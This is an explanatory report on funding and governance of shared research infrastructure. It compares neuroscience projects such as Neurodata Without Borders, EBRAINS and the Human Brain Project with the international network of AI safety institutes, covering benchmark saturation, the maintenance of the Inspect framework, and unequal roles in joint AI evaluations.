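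The people who benefit from upkeep also have little reason to pay for it. Suppose a standard costs $1 million a year to maintain and saves 200 laboratories $10,000 each. Together they save $2 million, but no single laboratory would spend $1 million to save $10,000, and each can download the standard no matter who pays. Governments are also tempted to let others pay when most of a tool's users live abroad.

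Funders do sometimes pay for existing resources. In October 2026 the European Commission announced €57 million for three established biology databases, including €30 million for UniProt, a protein database (Allueva y Álava, 2026, *European Commission grants €57 million to critical open data resources*). The Brussels Times' *EU invests €65m to bolster key biotech data amid funding vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that some such databases depend on fragmented, short-term funding. The institute that runs or co-runs all three has over 30 open resources and relies on its member states and many other funders. The three databases were already famous, and the Commission could present them as essential to AI and biotechnology, so they were easier to promote than a file format for recordings from mouse neurons.

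### The Neurodata Without Borders grant

Neurodata Without Borders (NWB), the standard for recordings from neurons, was founded in 2014 and at first relied mostly on the Kavli Foundation for funding. The BRAIN Initiative began to contribute only months before the 2019 release. From 2021, its main grant provided more than $1 million a year, according to The Transmitter. The grant paid for maintaining the software, training researchers and adding newer methods, such as programs that track an animal's posture on video.

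The grant ended on 28 February 2026 without a replacement. Neurodata Without Borders had warned in January that losing the grant would dissolve the team that develops and maintains the standard. In May, it was still asking supporters to raise the matter with public and private funders, and it appears not to have announced a new main grant since. Smaller grants can still pay for some tasks, including a new programming interface.

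Existing NWB files will still open. Oliver Rübel, one of the grant's two leaders, compared the software to roads that stay usable for a while even if nobody fills the potholes or builds a road to the new city. A laboratory with a new kind of instrument might invent its own way to store recordings because no agreed one exists. After a few years, other people's programs might be able to read a smaller share of new data. Rübel also fears that users will leave if nobody answers their questions.

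NWB has therefore lost its main funder, but it is too early to know whether the standard will decline. Maryann Martone, who took part in its early planning, said of research software in general that "nobody has solved the sustainability problem". She thinks the projects that last longest have several funders.

### The BRAIN Initiative's shrinking base

Congress funds the BRAIN Initiative through two streams. The base comes through the yearly budgets of ten NIH institutes and centres. The rest comes from the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law that set a different amount in advance for each fiscal year from 2017 to 2026. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* gives the figures up to 2025, and the Society for Neuroscience's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026) gives those for 2026.

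| Fiscal year | Base ($ million) | Cures Act ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 468 | 152 | 620 |
| 2023 | 230 | 450 | 680 |
| 2024 | 230 | 172 | 402 |
| 2025 | 230 | 91 | 321 |
| 2026 | 234 | 195 | 429 |

In 2023 Congress cut the base by $238 million, but the total still grew because the Cures Act money rose by $298 million. That increase was temporary and Congress did not restore the base, so by 2025 the programme had lost more than half of its 2023 budget. Rübel said the later cuts also made his team less likely to win other kinds of BRAIN Initiative grants.

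Lack of money in 2026 cannot fully explain what happened to NWB. Congress raised the programme's total budget by a third only weeks before the grant ended, and NWB had been costing about 0.25% of that total. However, 45% of the 2026 budget came from a law in its final year, which may have made officials wary of new multi-year commitments.

The House bill for 2027 contains no direct Cures Act money, according to a summary by House Appropriations Committee Democrats. If the base stayed at $234 million, the programme would shrink by 45% in one year. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* reports that 150 organisations asked for $468 million, which would double the base and return it to its 2022 level.

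Applicants also have less time to compete for the remaining funding. One new BRAIN Initiative call in September 2026 gave them about a month to apply, which a former grant holder called "crazy" in The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026).

### From the Human Brain Project to EBRAINS

Europe's Human Brain Project prepared earlier for the end of its funding. In 2019, four years before the funding stopped, it created EBRAINS and a legal body to run it. According to EBRAINS, the independent experts who assessed the project praised its "rigorous programme to ensure the sustainability of its developments".

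The main successor grant, EBRAINS 2.0, provides €38 million from January 2024 to December 2026 (EBRAINS, 2026) for 59 partners in 16 countries. That is about €12.7 million a year, compared with roughly €40 million a year from the EU during the Human Brain Project. Funding for upkeep probably fell by less than this difference, because the original project also paid for a great deal of research.

EBRAINS also receives fees from its national members and money from other EU projects. *Human Brain Project Partnering Projects Meeting* (Lorents, Colin and colleagues, 2023) described a planned move from central European funding to national funding. The move is still under way. According to EBRAINS, an 18-month, €1.43 million project that began in June 2026 is preparing a permanent legal form and a financial plan. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists the full operating phase as 2029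 to 2036.

EBRAINS 2.0 ends five months before work under the next large grant is due to start. The EU has offered €32 million for that next phase, which is due to begin in June 2027, according to the European Research Executive Agency's *RIs services to support health research, accelerate the green transition*. Member fees and smaller projects may keep the basic services running during the gap, but engineers paid from the main grant may look for other jobs.

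CORDIS's *Implementing digital services to empower neuroscience research for health* requires applicants for the new funding to operate the existing services and also to add AI tools, develop new AI models for neuroscience and build a platform for testing brain-inspired AI. If these additions also need upkeep, the next grant will have to cover more services than this one.

Most of the Human Brain Project's main services survived after the project ended. In 2016 it released six platforms, for organising data, simulating brains, analysing medical records, large-scale computing, brain-like computer chips and robotics. After the project, EBRAINS still offered datasets, the brain atlas, simulation tools, supercomputer access, and the chip and robotics platforms. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, a summary of the successor project's work up to June 2025, reports that platform services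 ran reliably and that the atlases and simulators grew.

The summary does not mention the Medical Informatics Platform, which 60 hospitals had installed by the end of the Human Brain Project, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*. That omission is weak evidence of decline, since other EBRAINS projects could support the platform. Smaller tools are harder to track. BioTechniques' *The Human Brain Project* reports more than 160 digital tools from the project, and some may no longer be maintained even if the central platform is healthy.

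EBRAINS and NWB fared differently partly because the EU kept funding EBRAINS, though at a lower rate. EBRAINS also had its own legal entity, which could apply for grants and collect fees.

### Test sets wear out

AI safety institutes also have software to maintain, and they have to write new tests as well as repair old ones, because a test set becomes less useful as models improve. Brain archives mostly avoid the cost of replacing old data, because a scan from 2015 still describes the same brain.

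FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, lasted little more than a year as a test of the best models. The best score was about 5% when Epoch launched it in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the one remaining problem that no earlier model had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish the best models.

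SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix problems in real software projects, declined for other reasons. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that the test had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the automatic checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Contamination can inflate a score and faulty checks can lower it, so the scores are hard to interpret.

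New questions would solve saturation and, for a time, contamination. Fixing faulty scoring requires people who understand the task well enough to recognise a correct answer that the test's designers did not expect.

A short working life quickly raises the cost. Suppose an institute wants ten current test sets, each costing £300,000 to write and check:

```
Each lasts 3 years:     10 × £300,000 / 3          = £1.0 million a year
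Each lasts 14 months:   10 × £300,000 × 12 / 14    = £2.6 million a year
```

The institute must also run the old and new tests side by side on several models. If it just replaced the old tests, it could not tell whether a change in scores came from the models or the questions.

Some saturated tests are still useful. When models answer nearly all the questions about a dangerous laboratory procedure, the institute learns that they know about the procedure. It then needs a harder test to find out whether they can help someone carry it out.

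Keeping the questions secret slows contamination but does not stop models from improving. Secrecy also makes the cost harder to share, because a government has little reason to pay for questions it is not allowed to see.

### If Britain stopped paying for Inspect

Each institute depends mainly on its own government. The British government gave £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became its institute. Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American institute in fiscal year 2024, and Canada promised C$50 million over five years when it launched its own in November 2024. The Network's members began with uneven funding, though these sums are a poor guide to what they spend now. The Network also started with no common fund to maintain a tool if one member dropped it.

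The British institute created Inspect, the evaluation framework, and maintains it with Meridian Labs, an outside software developer. Anyone may copy and change the code, so if Britain withdrew its funding, the other members could still run the same tests on the same models the next day.

Problems would begin when, for example, an AI company changed how outside programs connect to its models, or released an agent that uses tools Inspect cannot record. Members with enough engineers could write their own fixes. But if Japan and Canada handled the agent's tools differently, their scores might differ for reasons unrelated to the model, as happened in the Network's first joint exercise. Institutes with few engineers would have to choose one of these fixes or keep using the old version.

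A member could also take over Inspect, or the Network could move to another framework, such as Singapore's Moonshot. Either would be easier if a second team already had the knowledge and authority to publish new versions. Meridian Labs has some of that knowledge, but it would still need money to pay its staff.

The brain cases suggest that shared tools with one main payer will usually fail when that payer's priorities change. Failure here means that updates no longer keep up with new models or instruments, or that users split among incompatible versions. The payer can let a grant expire while it concentrates on something else, without ever deciding to abandon the tool. Users elsewhere depend on the tool but have no say in the payer's budget, and none of them has a duty to step in.

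This prediction is an inference from only two cases, NWB and EBRAINS. It would be wrong if tools like these usually stayed current for two years after their main funder withdrew, whether volunteers or a new funder maintained them. NWB will be a useful early test, because its two years end in February 2028.

### Open code and cheap programming

The best argument against this prediction is that maintaining software no longer needs much money. Open-source code remains available after its first owner leaves, and AI agents can now do many programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. One engineer with such agents might keep Inspect compatible with new models, which once took a small team.

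For routine repairs this is probably right. Suppose a tool costs $1 million a year, of which $600,000 pays for routine programming, and AI reduces that part by 80%:

```
Routine programming:   $600,000 × 0.20 = $120,000
Everything else:                         $400,000
New yearly cost:                         $520,000
```

A bill of $520,000 is easier to cover from several small grants, but it still needs funding. The remaining work includes training users, checking that changes are safe and settling disagreements about what the standard should contain. An AI agent can write two competing versions of an addition to NWB in an afternoon, but laboratories still have to agree on one. Easier programming may even increase the number of incompatible versions, because each institute can build the one it prefers.

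The argument is weaker for test sets. AI can help write questions and find faulty scoring, but institutes still need experts to confirm that a test measures the intended ability, especially on dangerous subjects where few people are allowed to see the material. The AI progress that makes programming cheaper also makes each test obsolete sooner. Inspect therefore has a fair chance of surviving the loss of British money, much better than a shared collection of difficult, current test questions would have.

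## Inequality between rich and poor partners

Money keeps a shared tool running, but a poorer partner may also lack equipment, a say in the design of the research, and credit or other benefits from the results. A partner can gain any of these four things without the others.

Hospitals in Egypt, Uganda, Ghana, Malawi and Algeria collected fetal ultrasound scans from 120 patients for a study led from Barcelona. Ten people at African institutions became co-authors for collecting the images, but the design, computing and analysis took place in Europe. The team trained its model on a single consumer graphics card, so equipment was not the obstacle to doing this work in Africa. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this study with SAfriSenti, a project in which South African universities tested language models on more than 115,000 tweets in five southern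 African languages. SAfriSenti had no dedicated funding and relied on volunteers to label the tweets, but its researchers chose the question, ran the tests and published the results themselves.

### Whose brains are in the data

Large online collections of brain data, such as the Human Connectome Project and UK Biobank, come mostly from people of European ancestry. The Transmitter's *Sharing Africa's brain data*, an interview with the neuroscientist Amadi Ihunwo, cites a 2020 review of research on brain disorders, in which people of African descent made up less than 5% of participants on average. Africa alone has nearly a fifth of the world's population. Many of these participants probably live in the United States or Europe, so the share of data from Africa itself is likely even smaller.

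With so few participants, researchers often can't tell whether a finding applies to the smaller group. Suppose a study scans 500 patients with schizophrenia and 500 healthy people, and 5% of each group are of African descent. If ENIGMA's figure for the hippocampus in schizophrenia, a reduction of 0.46 standard deviations, held for everyone, the study would measure the difference with these standard errors:

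```
African descent (25 patients, 25 healthy):    √(1/25 + 1/25)   = 0.283
Everyone else (475 patients, 475 healthy):    √(1/475 + 1/475) = 0.065
```

The difference is about seven times the standard error in the larger group but only 1.6 times in the smaller group, people of African descent. In the smaller group, the study would miss a difference of this size more often than not, and it could not distinguish it from a difference half as large.

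A finding from one population may still hold in another, and a little local data can sometimes correct a model that performs poorly in a new population. After the Barcelona team adapted its model using data from a few patients in each new setting, the model was highly accurate on the African scans. But the team could adapt and check the model only because African hospitals had supplied scans.

Recruiting more people of African descent in Chicago or London would fill only part of the gap. Donald, Maina and colleagues write in *What is next in African neuroscience?* (2022) that African populations have the greatest genetic diversity in the world and face unique stresses on brain health. A study in Chicago could capture some of the genetic diversity but few of the local stresses.

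### Why data leave Africa

Ihunwo heads the School of Anatomical Sciences at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg and helps lead BRIDGE, the project on sharing brain data across borders. After a BRIDGE workshop in Marrakesh in April 2025, he told The Transmitter that data used to leave Africa without the involvement of researchers there, which is why people now worry about "data colonialism". He wants African researchers to take part from the start. He considers African data "virtually mandatory" for progress in neuroscience and does not object to sharing as such.

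Little of this data is in a form that others can use. Members of the BRIDGE collaboration published the first MRI dataset from Nigeria only in March 2025, after persuading individual diagnostic centres to provide scans. BRIDGE has no dedicated money for storage hardware, but it can train young African scientists to use open-source tools and offer them Brainlife, a free analysis platform based at the University of Texas at Austin. A scientist in Port Harcourt could design a study, run the analysis and write the paper, but would still depend on an American university for the platform.

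Wogu, Ogoh and colleagues, in *FAIR African brain data*, collected brain data in Africa to find out what prevents it from meeting the FAIR goals, and then surveyed other African neuroscientists. The respondents ranked technical problems first, followed by economic and socio-cultural ones. Ihunwo puts more weight on who takes part. They may differ because a survey about FAIR data draws attention to formats and storage. Better storage would let African institutions keep and share their data, but it would not ensure that they helped to choose the research questions.

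ENIGMA shares credit more widely than the older pattern Ihunwo describes. Its papers list scientists from the contributing sites as authors, and members can propose new studies to a working group. However, a site can contribute only if it has trained staff and a computer to run ENIGMA's scripts. The people who led the work usually appear at either end of the author list, and authorship counts for less in the middle of a hundred names. A site could contribute to ten papers as a middle author without choosing the research question for any of them.

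### American money for foreign partners

American funding has become harder for many foreign partners to get since 2025. NIH used to let an American university that held a grant pass part of it to a laboratory abroad through what is called a foreign subaward. On 1 May 2025, NIH announced that it would issue no new or renewed grants containing foreign subawards until it had a better system for tracking the money. In the new system, the foreign laboratory receives its own award, linked to the American one, and answers to NIH directly.

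A separate award could strengthen a foreign partner's position, because the American university would no longer control the partner's share of the money. But the partner would have to register with the US government and manage the reporting itself, which is easier for a large European university than for a small hospital.

The transition also exposed foreign partners to more risk than American ones. Suppose a subaward paid the technician who runs a hospital's scanner in Nairobi, and the grant came up for renewal in June 2025. The hospital would keep its credit for earlier work but might have to stop scanning, while the American university could continue to analyse the scans it already had.

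### Twelve African projects that evaluated AI

Adan and colleagues, at Oxford, the University of the Witwatersrand and the Centre for AI Security and Access, have made the most detailed study of this inequality in AI testing. They call an evaluation independent if the evaluators can choose their methods, interpret the results and publish them without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their resources. The evaluators must also be able to repeat the test and continue the work.

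The study separates two kinds of control. Design authority is the power to decide what to test and how to score it, while infrastructure authority is control over computing power, data, funding and model access. The researchers searched for African evaluation projects carried out between November 2022 and December 2025, examined 47 candidates in detail and kept 12. Three people coded every project separately, then discussed their disagreements until they reached consensus.

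| Pattern | Who designed the work | Who controlled the resources | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | outsiders, or both sides | outsiders | 4 |
| Dependent innovation | African researchers | outsiders, or the project used none | 5 |
| Constrained independence | African researchers | African researchers, at least partly | 3 |

The Barcelona study is an extractive collaboration. Uhura, a set of science and truthfulness questions in six African languages, is dependent innovation. The African research community Masakhane designed it but ran the tests through OpenAI's and Anthropic's online services, partly with free credits from OpenAI. Either company could have ended the work by withdrawing access. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation that tested speech recognition in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu, reached constrained independence with a grant from the Hewlett Foundation.

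Sunbird's study needed about 20 hours on high-end chips, which would cost $60 at an illustrative price of $3 an hour. Keeping access was the greater difficulty for most of these projects. IrokoBench, a test in 17 African languages, drew on five short-term sources of support. None of the company programmes that the projects used renews automatically, so researchers must reapply. A team may therefore hesitate to publish findings that would embarrass a developer. This risk is plausible, but Adan and colleagues do not document a case in which a team softened its findings.

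Projects with African design but outside resources never achieved more than partial independence. The researchers acknowledge that their definition of independence includes the ability to run and repeat tests, which weakens this finding. Some of their classifications are also debatable. They counted Lelapa AI's free computing credits from Microsoft as partial control of resources, but counted three other projects that used free credits as having none.

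The study is more persuasive on continuity. None of the 12 projects documented a lasting combination of its own computing power, a permanent team and a multi-year mandate. Kenya's AI safety institute has the team and the mandate, but public records do not show that it has dedicated computing power.

### Twenty-nine roles in the joint tests

A shortage of money alone could explain the African cases. To check this, Adan and colleagues also coded the role of every member in the Network's three joint testing exercises. Most members are rich, so if money were the only cause, most should have both designed and run tests.

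The researchers made one record for each member in each exercise, 29 in total. There were ten members in each of the first two exercises and nine in the third, which the United States did not join. For each record, the researchers noted whether the member's institute helped to design the tests, whether it ran models, whether it had direct access to them, how well the methods worked in its language, and what credit it received. The report on the 2024 pilot names only the three members that led it, so seven of the 29 roles are unknown. The table counts only the known roles.

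| Institute | Led | Led or designed new parts | Ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Japan | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| United States | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Australia | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| France | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| South Korea | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Kenya | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
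| EU AI Office | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Canada | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

Running models and designing tests usually went together. An institute led or designed something new in 12 of the 13 known roles where it also ran models, but in only two of the nine where it ran none. Leaders account for much of this difference, since every leader did both. Without them, the counts are four out of five and two out of nine, which show the same pattern but are too small to establish a cause.

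Kenya's role grew between exercises. In February 2025, its staff judged and analysed answers in Swahili. For the July exercise on AI agents, they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the tools the agent would need. France was the only other country outside the leaders to contribute new tasks. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules. Australia, France and South Korea also helped design the July exercise without leading it, and all three ran models.

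The EU's AI Office was in the reverse position in July, when it ran cybersecurity tests that others had designed. Similarly, an ordinary ENIGMA site runs a working group's script on its own scans. Such a partner gains practice and can check the results, but has little influence over what is studied.

National income cannot explain the whole pattern, because Canada ran no models in either exercise and mainly translated, judged and analysed answers, much as Kenya did in February. Credit in these exercises evidently did not depend on control, since Canada had about nine authors on the July paper, by the researchers' estimate, while France, which wrote new tasks and ran its own tests, had six.

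#### Errors in the languages of absent partners

In the July exercise, automatic judges disagreed with people in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge model. Disagreement was usually highest for Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. Adan and colleagues conclude that the tools worked worst for the people with the least control over them. India is not a member of the Network, and Kenya did not control the scoring.

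Their explanation is reasonable, but the February exercise fits it poorly. The highest rate of disagreement was in Japanese, although Japan was one of the leaders and ran its own tests. Models and judges may do badly in a language for many reasons, such as a lack of training text, and having a say in the exercise does not remove them. Japan's position did help its institute check the judge's errors in detail, which would be harder for a member with fewer staff and no access to the model.

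#### What the records leave out

All the evidence comes from public documents, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than anyone else's. Kenya may have run a model even if a report does not mention it. The documents also do not show whether Canada and Kenya wanted to run models or agreed to specialise in languages. The researchers plan interviews to find out.

The two parts of the study also overlap, because Kenya's work in two of the joint exercises appears among the 12 African projects. The joint tests add to the African evidence but do not independently confirm it. Even with these limits, the records are good evidence about who publicly led and ran the tests, though weak evidence about why.

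### What to test when money is short

In July 2026 the French institute INESIA published advice on what evaluators should prioritise when resources are limited. According to UK AISI's summary, INESIA recommends that evaluators first establish what decision the work will inform, who will make it, and which results would change what happens next. It also recommends starting with light tests to look for signs of a problem worth deeper study, and stating limitations clearly in reports.

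Suppose a Kenyan ministry wants a chatbot to answer questions about benefits in Swahili, and the Kenyan institute can afford one small study. Testing whether the chatbot helps fraudsters impersonate officials could change the ministry's decision to launch it. The institute might begin with 30 attempts to get such help and pay for a larger study if any succeeded. A translated test of general knowledge would produce a score that others could compare, but the ministry might launch the chatbot whatever the result.

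The 30 attempts would probably reveal a common fault but could easily miss a rare one. If the fraud worked 5% of the time, all 30 attempts would fail about one time in five (0.95³⁰ = 0.21). The institute should therefore report that it found no sign of the problem in 30 attempts, rather than that the chatbot is safe.

Rich institutes face the same choice on a larger scale. According to the European Commission, researchers from the EU AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, describe a trade-off between an evaluation's effectiveness and the burden it imposes. However, in a February 2026 statement published by the UK's AISI, the Network advises evaluators to include quality checks, such as reading transcripts, even when resources are limited.

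NAAIMES notes that outside evaluators will often be short of resources, but treats it as an open question whether using versions of a test that need less computing power is good practice. The answer matters most to poorer members. If the Network accepted only the versions that need more computing power, it could exclude these members' results even without a rule against them.

The French advice is useful to an institute that can choose its own questions. Kenya could apply it to the ministry's chatbot, but would have much less freedom to do so in a joint exercise where another institute had already chosen the models and scoring rules.

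### Does every country need its own capacity?

The Network has good reason to let countries specialise. Singapore already has a platform and engineers who know it, while Kenya has people who can judge whether an answer in Swahili is harmful. If each does what it does best, the Network can test more languages for the same money. Experience in the 2024 pilot and the International Brain Laboratory suggests that a single platform also makes results easier to compare. Canada's role suggests that even a rich member may see no need to run every test.

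Outsiders do misunderstand other languages, which is the usual objection to specialisation, but specialisation already allows for this because native speakers translate the prompts and judge the answers. A stronger objection is that the leaders would not think to test for some harms. Swahili speakers could have translated the February prompts perfectly without adding any questions about the kinds of fraud common in Kenya. The July exercise included those tasks because Kenyan staff wrote them.

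Local needs also continue after an exercise ends. In February, the two models' results in Swahili differed by up to 31 percentage points, but the published paper does not say which results came from which model. A ministry choosing between them would need that information, and a new test when either developer released an update. Nothing in the public records gives Kenya the right to repeat the July tests or reuse the tools it helped to build.

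Repeating such a test may not require much money. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one project spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts by AI agents at various tasks, or $1.84 per attempt. The July exercise had 156 tasks on fraud and data leaks in each language:

```
One attempt at each task:     156 × $1.84      = $287
Ten attempts at each task:    156 × $1.84 × 10 = $2,870
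```

The actual cost could be much higher. Running one set of tasks for general-purpose assistants on a leading model can cost $2,829, and the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold depending on how researchers set up the agent. People would also have to read the transcripts, because the automatic judges were unreliable in Swahili. A small budget can't cover the most demanding tests, in which agents take millions of steps. Still, an institute that wants to repeat a modest test of local harms probably needs staff, the tasks and permission to use the models more than it needs a data centre.

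Specialisation therefore makes sense for hardware and software, but less for the choice of questions or the right to repeat a test. The study of the joint exercises recommends that every participant should:

- lead the work on at least one type of harm, including how to score it
- receive access to the models and computing power directly, on written terms that last several years
- have the automatic judges checked in its own language
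- be free to publish separately and to keep using the data and tools it helped to build

The last of these would take little effort. Giving every member a type of harm to lead on would be harder, because ten leaders would need longer to agree on common rules than two or three. A small institute might also prefer to use its limited staff time on the one test its government needs. The Network could compromise by rotating the lead among members and giving all of them the right to rerun their own tasks on a shared platform.

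### Translations more often than agendas

Without such changes, members that lack computing power or design authority will probably supply translations, annotations and test data more often than they set the agenda. The institute that runs the platform has to decide on models, prompts and scoring before the first test. It can easily hand out translation as a separate job afterwards, but sharing the earlier decisions would delay the start. Leaders also gain experience in each exercise, which makes them the obvious choice to lead the next one.

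This forecast is an inference from the 29 roles and from African scientists' experience with brain data. Adan and colleagues describe the pattern and warn that wider access can reproduce it, but do not predict how often it will occur. Kenya's ten tasks are evidence that a member can gain some influence over content without running models. The forecast would be wrong if, across the next three published joint exercises, members that ran no models chose the harms or scoring rules at least as often as they supplied translations or annotations. Kenya or Canada starting to run models and lead parts of the exercises would not refute the forecast, but it would mean that the inequality behind it was shrinking.

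## Central projects, federations and coordinating forums

Brain researchers have organised international work in three main ways. In a central project, one body holds the money and sets the programme. In a federation, members keep their own budgets and staff but sign agreements to follow common rules. In a coordinating forum, members meet and publish advice, and each member decides whether to follow it.

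| Form | Who holds the money | Who sets the rules | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central project | one funder, or a common budget | the project's leaders, within the funder's terms | a partner can refuse a task but may lose its funding |
| Federation | the members, who pay fees or lend staff | a board or assembly of members | a member can refuse before it signs, or leave |
| Coordinating forum | each member separately | the members, by agreement | any member, at any time |

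Suppose ten institutes want a common test of whether AI agents can break into hospital computers. The director of a central project could choose the test, pay for it and assign the work. In a federation, the board would agree on a protocol and every member would have to follow it. In a forum, three members might run the test and the other seven might not.

A single refusal matters most when every member has to approve a text. If each of ten members independently has a 90% chance of accepting a proposal, all ten will accept it 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If seven votes were enough, it would pass 99% of the time. These figures are illustrative, since real governments influence one another, but they help explain why documents that need unanimous approval often leave out disputed points.

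### The Human Brain Project dispute

A three-person executive committee that included Henry Markram ran the Human Brain Project, and the European Commission funded its core. In 2014 the project's leaders dropped a group of cognitive neuroscientists from the core plan for the next phase. On 7 July, 154 researchers sent the Commission an open letter complaining that the project was too narrow and badly governed. By early September more than 750 people had signed it.

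The Commission was about to review the project. The signatories asked for an open review of both its science and its management, by independent reviewers with varied approaches to neuroscience. If the Commission could not arrange this, they wanted it to move the money to grants for individual researchers' own projects.

They also pledged to boycott the "partnering projects", separate studies that national funders were supposed to pay for. The planners expected this national funding to make up about half of the project's €1 billion, so the boycott threatened the project's budget as well as its reputation. The leaders replied that cognitive neuroscience still belonged in the project and that the only question was how to integrate it.

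The project asked Wolfgang Marquardt, head of the Jülich research centre in Germany, to mediate. Although Jülich was a partner in the project, his committee's March 2015 report largely supported the critics. The committee objected that Markram chaired the decision-making bodies and also sat on the boards that advised them. It recommended returning cognitive neuroscience to the core of the project, pursuing fewer aims, making more realistic claims about brain simulation, and transferring control from a single university to a new international legal body.

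The project's board dissolved the executive committee and took over its role, and later brought in new groups in cognitive neuroscience. The legal body took until 2019 to set up. Most of the signatories had no vote in the project, but they succeeded because the Commission could withhold money and the project needed the cooperation of scientists and national funders. A central project can therefore change quickly once its funder is convinced, but people outside its leadership may have to protest publicly to convince the funder.

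### EBRAINS and the International Brain Laboratory

Seven institutions founded the new legal body that runs EBRAINS, according to *The EBRAINS National Node Network* (Leergaard, Adembri and colleagues, 2025). The body acts as a hub for a network of national nodes, which are groups of institutions that supply software, services and expertise in their own countries.

Between 2022 and 2025, a preparatory project drafted the statutes, business plan and formal agreements for this network. The institutions in each node had to decide who could sign for them and how they would pay the membership fee. The nodes signed their agreements in 2025, six years after the legal body began. Separate agreements set the level of service and support that users can expect. A board of national nodes coordinates training, helps add new services and recruits more countries.

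EBRAINS plans to become a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a legal form for joint projects by at least three EU states. Governments would become members, which could make funding steadier but would expose EBRAINS more directly to changes in national politics. Leergaard and colleagues, many of whom work at the hub or its nodes, describe how the federation is organized but don't test how well it works. EU grants still pay for much of the work, so EBRAINS keeps some features of a central project.

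The International Brain Laboratory, which began in 2017, combines the forms differently. Its main funders were the Simons Foundation and the Wellcome Trust, but the member laboratories made scientific decisions together. They planned to decide by consent, so a proposal would go ahead unless somebody had a very good argument against it, and preferring another method would not be enough. This rule suits a group that needs one protocol, because under full consensus a single reluctant laboratory could hold up the whole experiment.

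The Laboratory has since opened to outside groups. The Simons Foundation's *International Brain Laboratory Accepting Applications for New Collaborative Projects* (2025) invited them to propose large projects using the Laboratory's data, tools and protocols, with help from a central team of engineers. Applicants had to submit a two-page description by 1 November 2025. Newcomers get a tested system that they had no part in designing, so for them the Laboratory is closer to a central project.

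### The International Brain Initiative and BRIDGE

In December 2017, representatives of seven national and regional brain initiatives agreed to form the International Brain Initiative. The organisation lists meetings over the following two years in Daegu, Geneva, La Jolla, Shanghai and Vancouver, where members agreed on a vision, confirmed its structure and drafted a five-year outlook.

Its best-known product is the 2022 call for international data governance by Eke and colleagues, members of its Data Governance Task Force. EBRAINS's *Why neuroscience needs international data governance* lists four recommendations: treat governance as a priority from the start, develop common principles, develop practical tools and guidance, and educate researchers. The Kavli Foundation's *Connecting Neuroscience* adds that any framework would have to conform to national laws. The call could therefore help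 scientists deal with conflicting rules, but it gave nobody the power to change them.

BRIDGE took up this work. Its long-term goal is a permanent global consortium that would write and run a governance framework for brain and mental health data, according to INCF's *Developing an International Data Governance Framework (IDGF)*. The consortium would be modeled on the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), which writes technical standards and model policies for sharing genetic data. GA4GH and INCF had already started a joint group on connecting brain and genetic data, according to INCF's *Two leading standards bodies launch Neuroscience Community* (2023).

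By the start of 2026, BRIDGE's members had published the Nigerian MRI dataset and held two annual workshops. At the second, participants prepared papers and explored new governance tools. They hoped to lay the groundwork for an international brain coalition, but the coalition and the handbook on data sharing were still in preparation. Four years after the 2022 call first appeared online, its supporters had made contacts, provided training and written drafts, but had apparently not produced any common rules that archives in several countries had to follow.

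The Initiative continued in much the same way in 2026. In July it held a workshop on the responsible use of AI with brain data (International Brain Initiative's *Operationalizing Responsible AI Processing of Brain Data*). In September it held its planned workshop on Indigenous data in Vancouver and selected new fellows for international exchanges, according to the International Brain Initiative's *A conversation with the International Centre for Neuroscience and Ethics*. Such meetings may lead to collaborations, but their effect is hard to measure.

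### The case for a coordinating body

*Global brain research in the era of national data sovereignty* goes further than workshops and argues for an international body to coordinate data governance. Its argument has five steps:

1. AI makes data more valuable, so governments tighten their control.
2. Brain research depends on large, varied datasets from many countries.
3. Better imaging and computing make brain data more useful to science and more important to governments at the same time.
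4. Without coordination, national restrictions may exclude some populations, slow research and deepen inequality.
5. Neuroscience therefore needs a body that can align the priorities of researchers and regulators.

The American and Chinese rules on data exports support the first step. The second step is also sound, but data can sometimes be useful without leaving the country. *Research Data Security and Sovereignty in Europe* (Wojcik, 2026) proposes a form of federated analysis, though the sites would still have to agree on formats, security and who may run an analysis.

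The third step assumes that governments will restrict brain data because of what the data are. *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from*, a 2026 opinion article in The Transmitter, argues that laws should instead regulate how people use the data, which would protect basic research. If legislators did this, scientists would have less need for a new body. But a government that distrusts a foreign laboratory may also distrust its promises about how it will use the data, so this approach works better for privacy than for national security.

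On the fourth step, *An Intelligent Infrastructure as a Foundation for Modern Science* (2025) agrees that differences between national rules can hinder data sharing and delay research. Scientists can still start very large projects, such as the International Consortium for Primate Brain Mapping, which they launched in Shanghai in September 2025 with a 25-year plan that draws on expertise in two dozen countries (*China launches ambitious collaboration to map primate brains*, Science, 2025). The launch is some evidence against the most pessimistic forecasts, but it does not prove that human data will be shared across borders.

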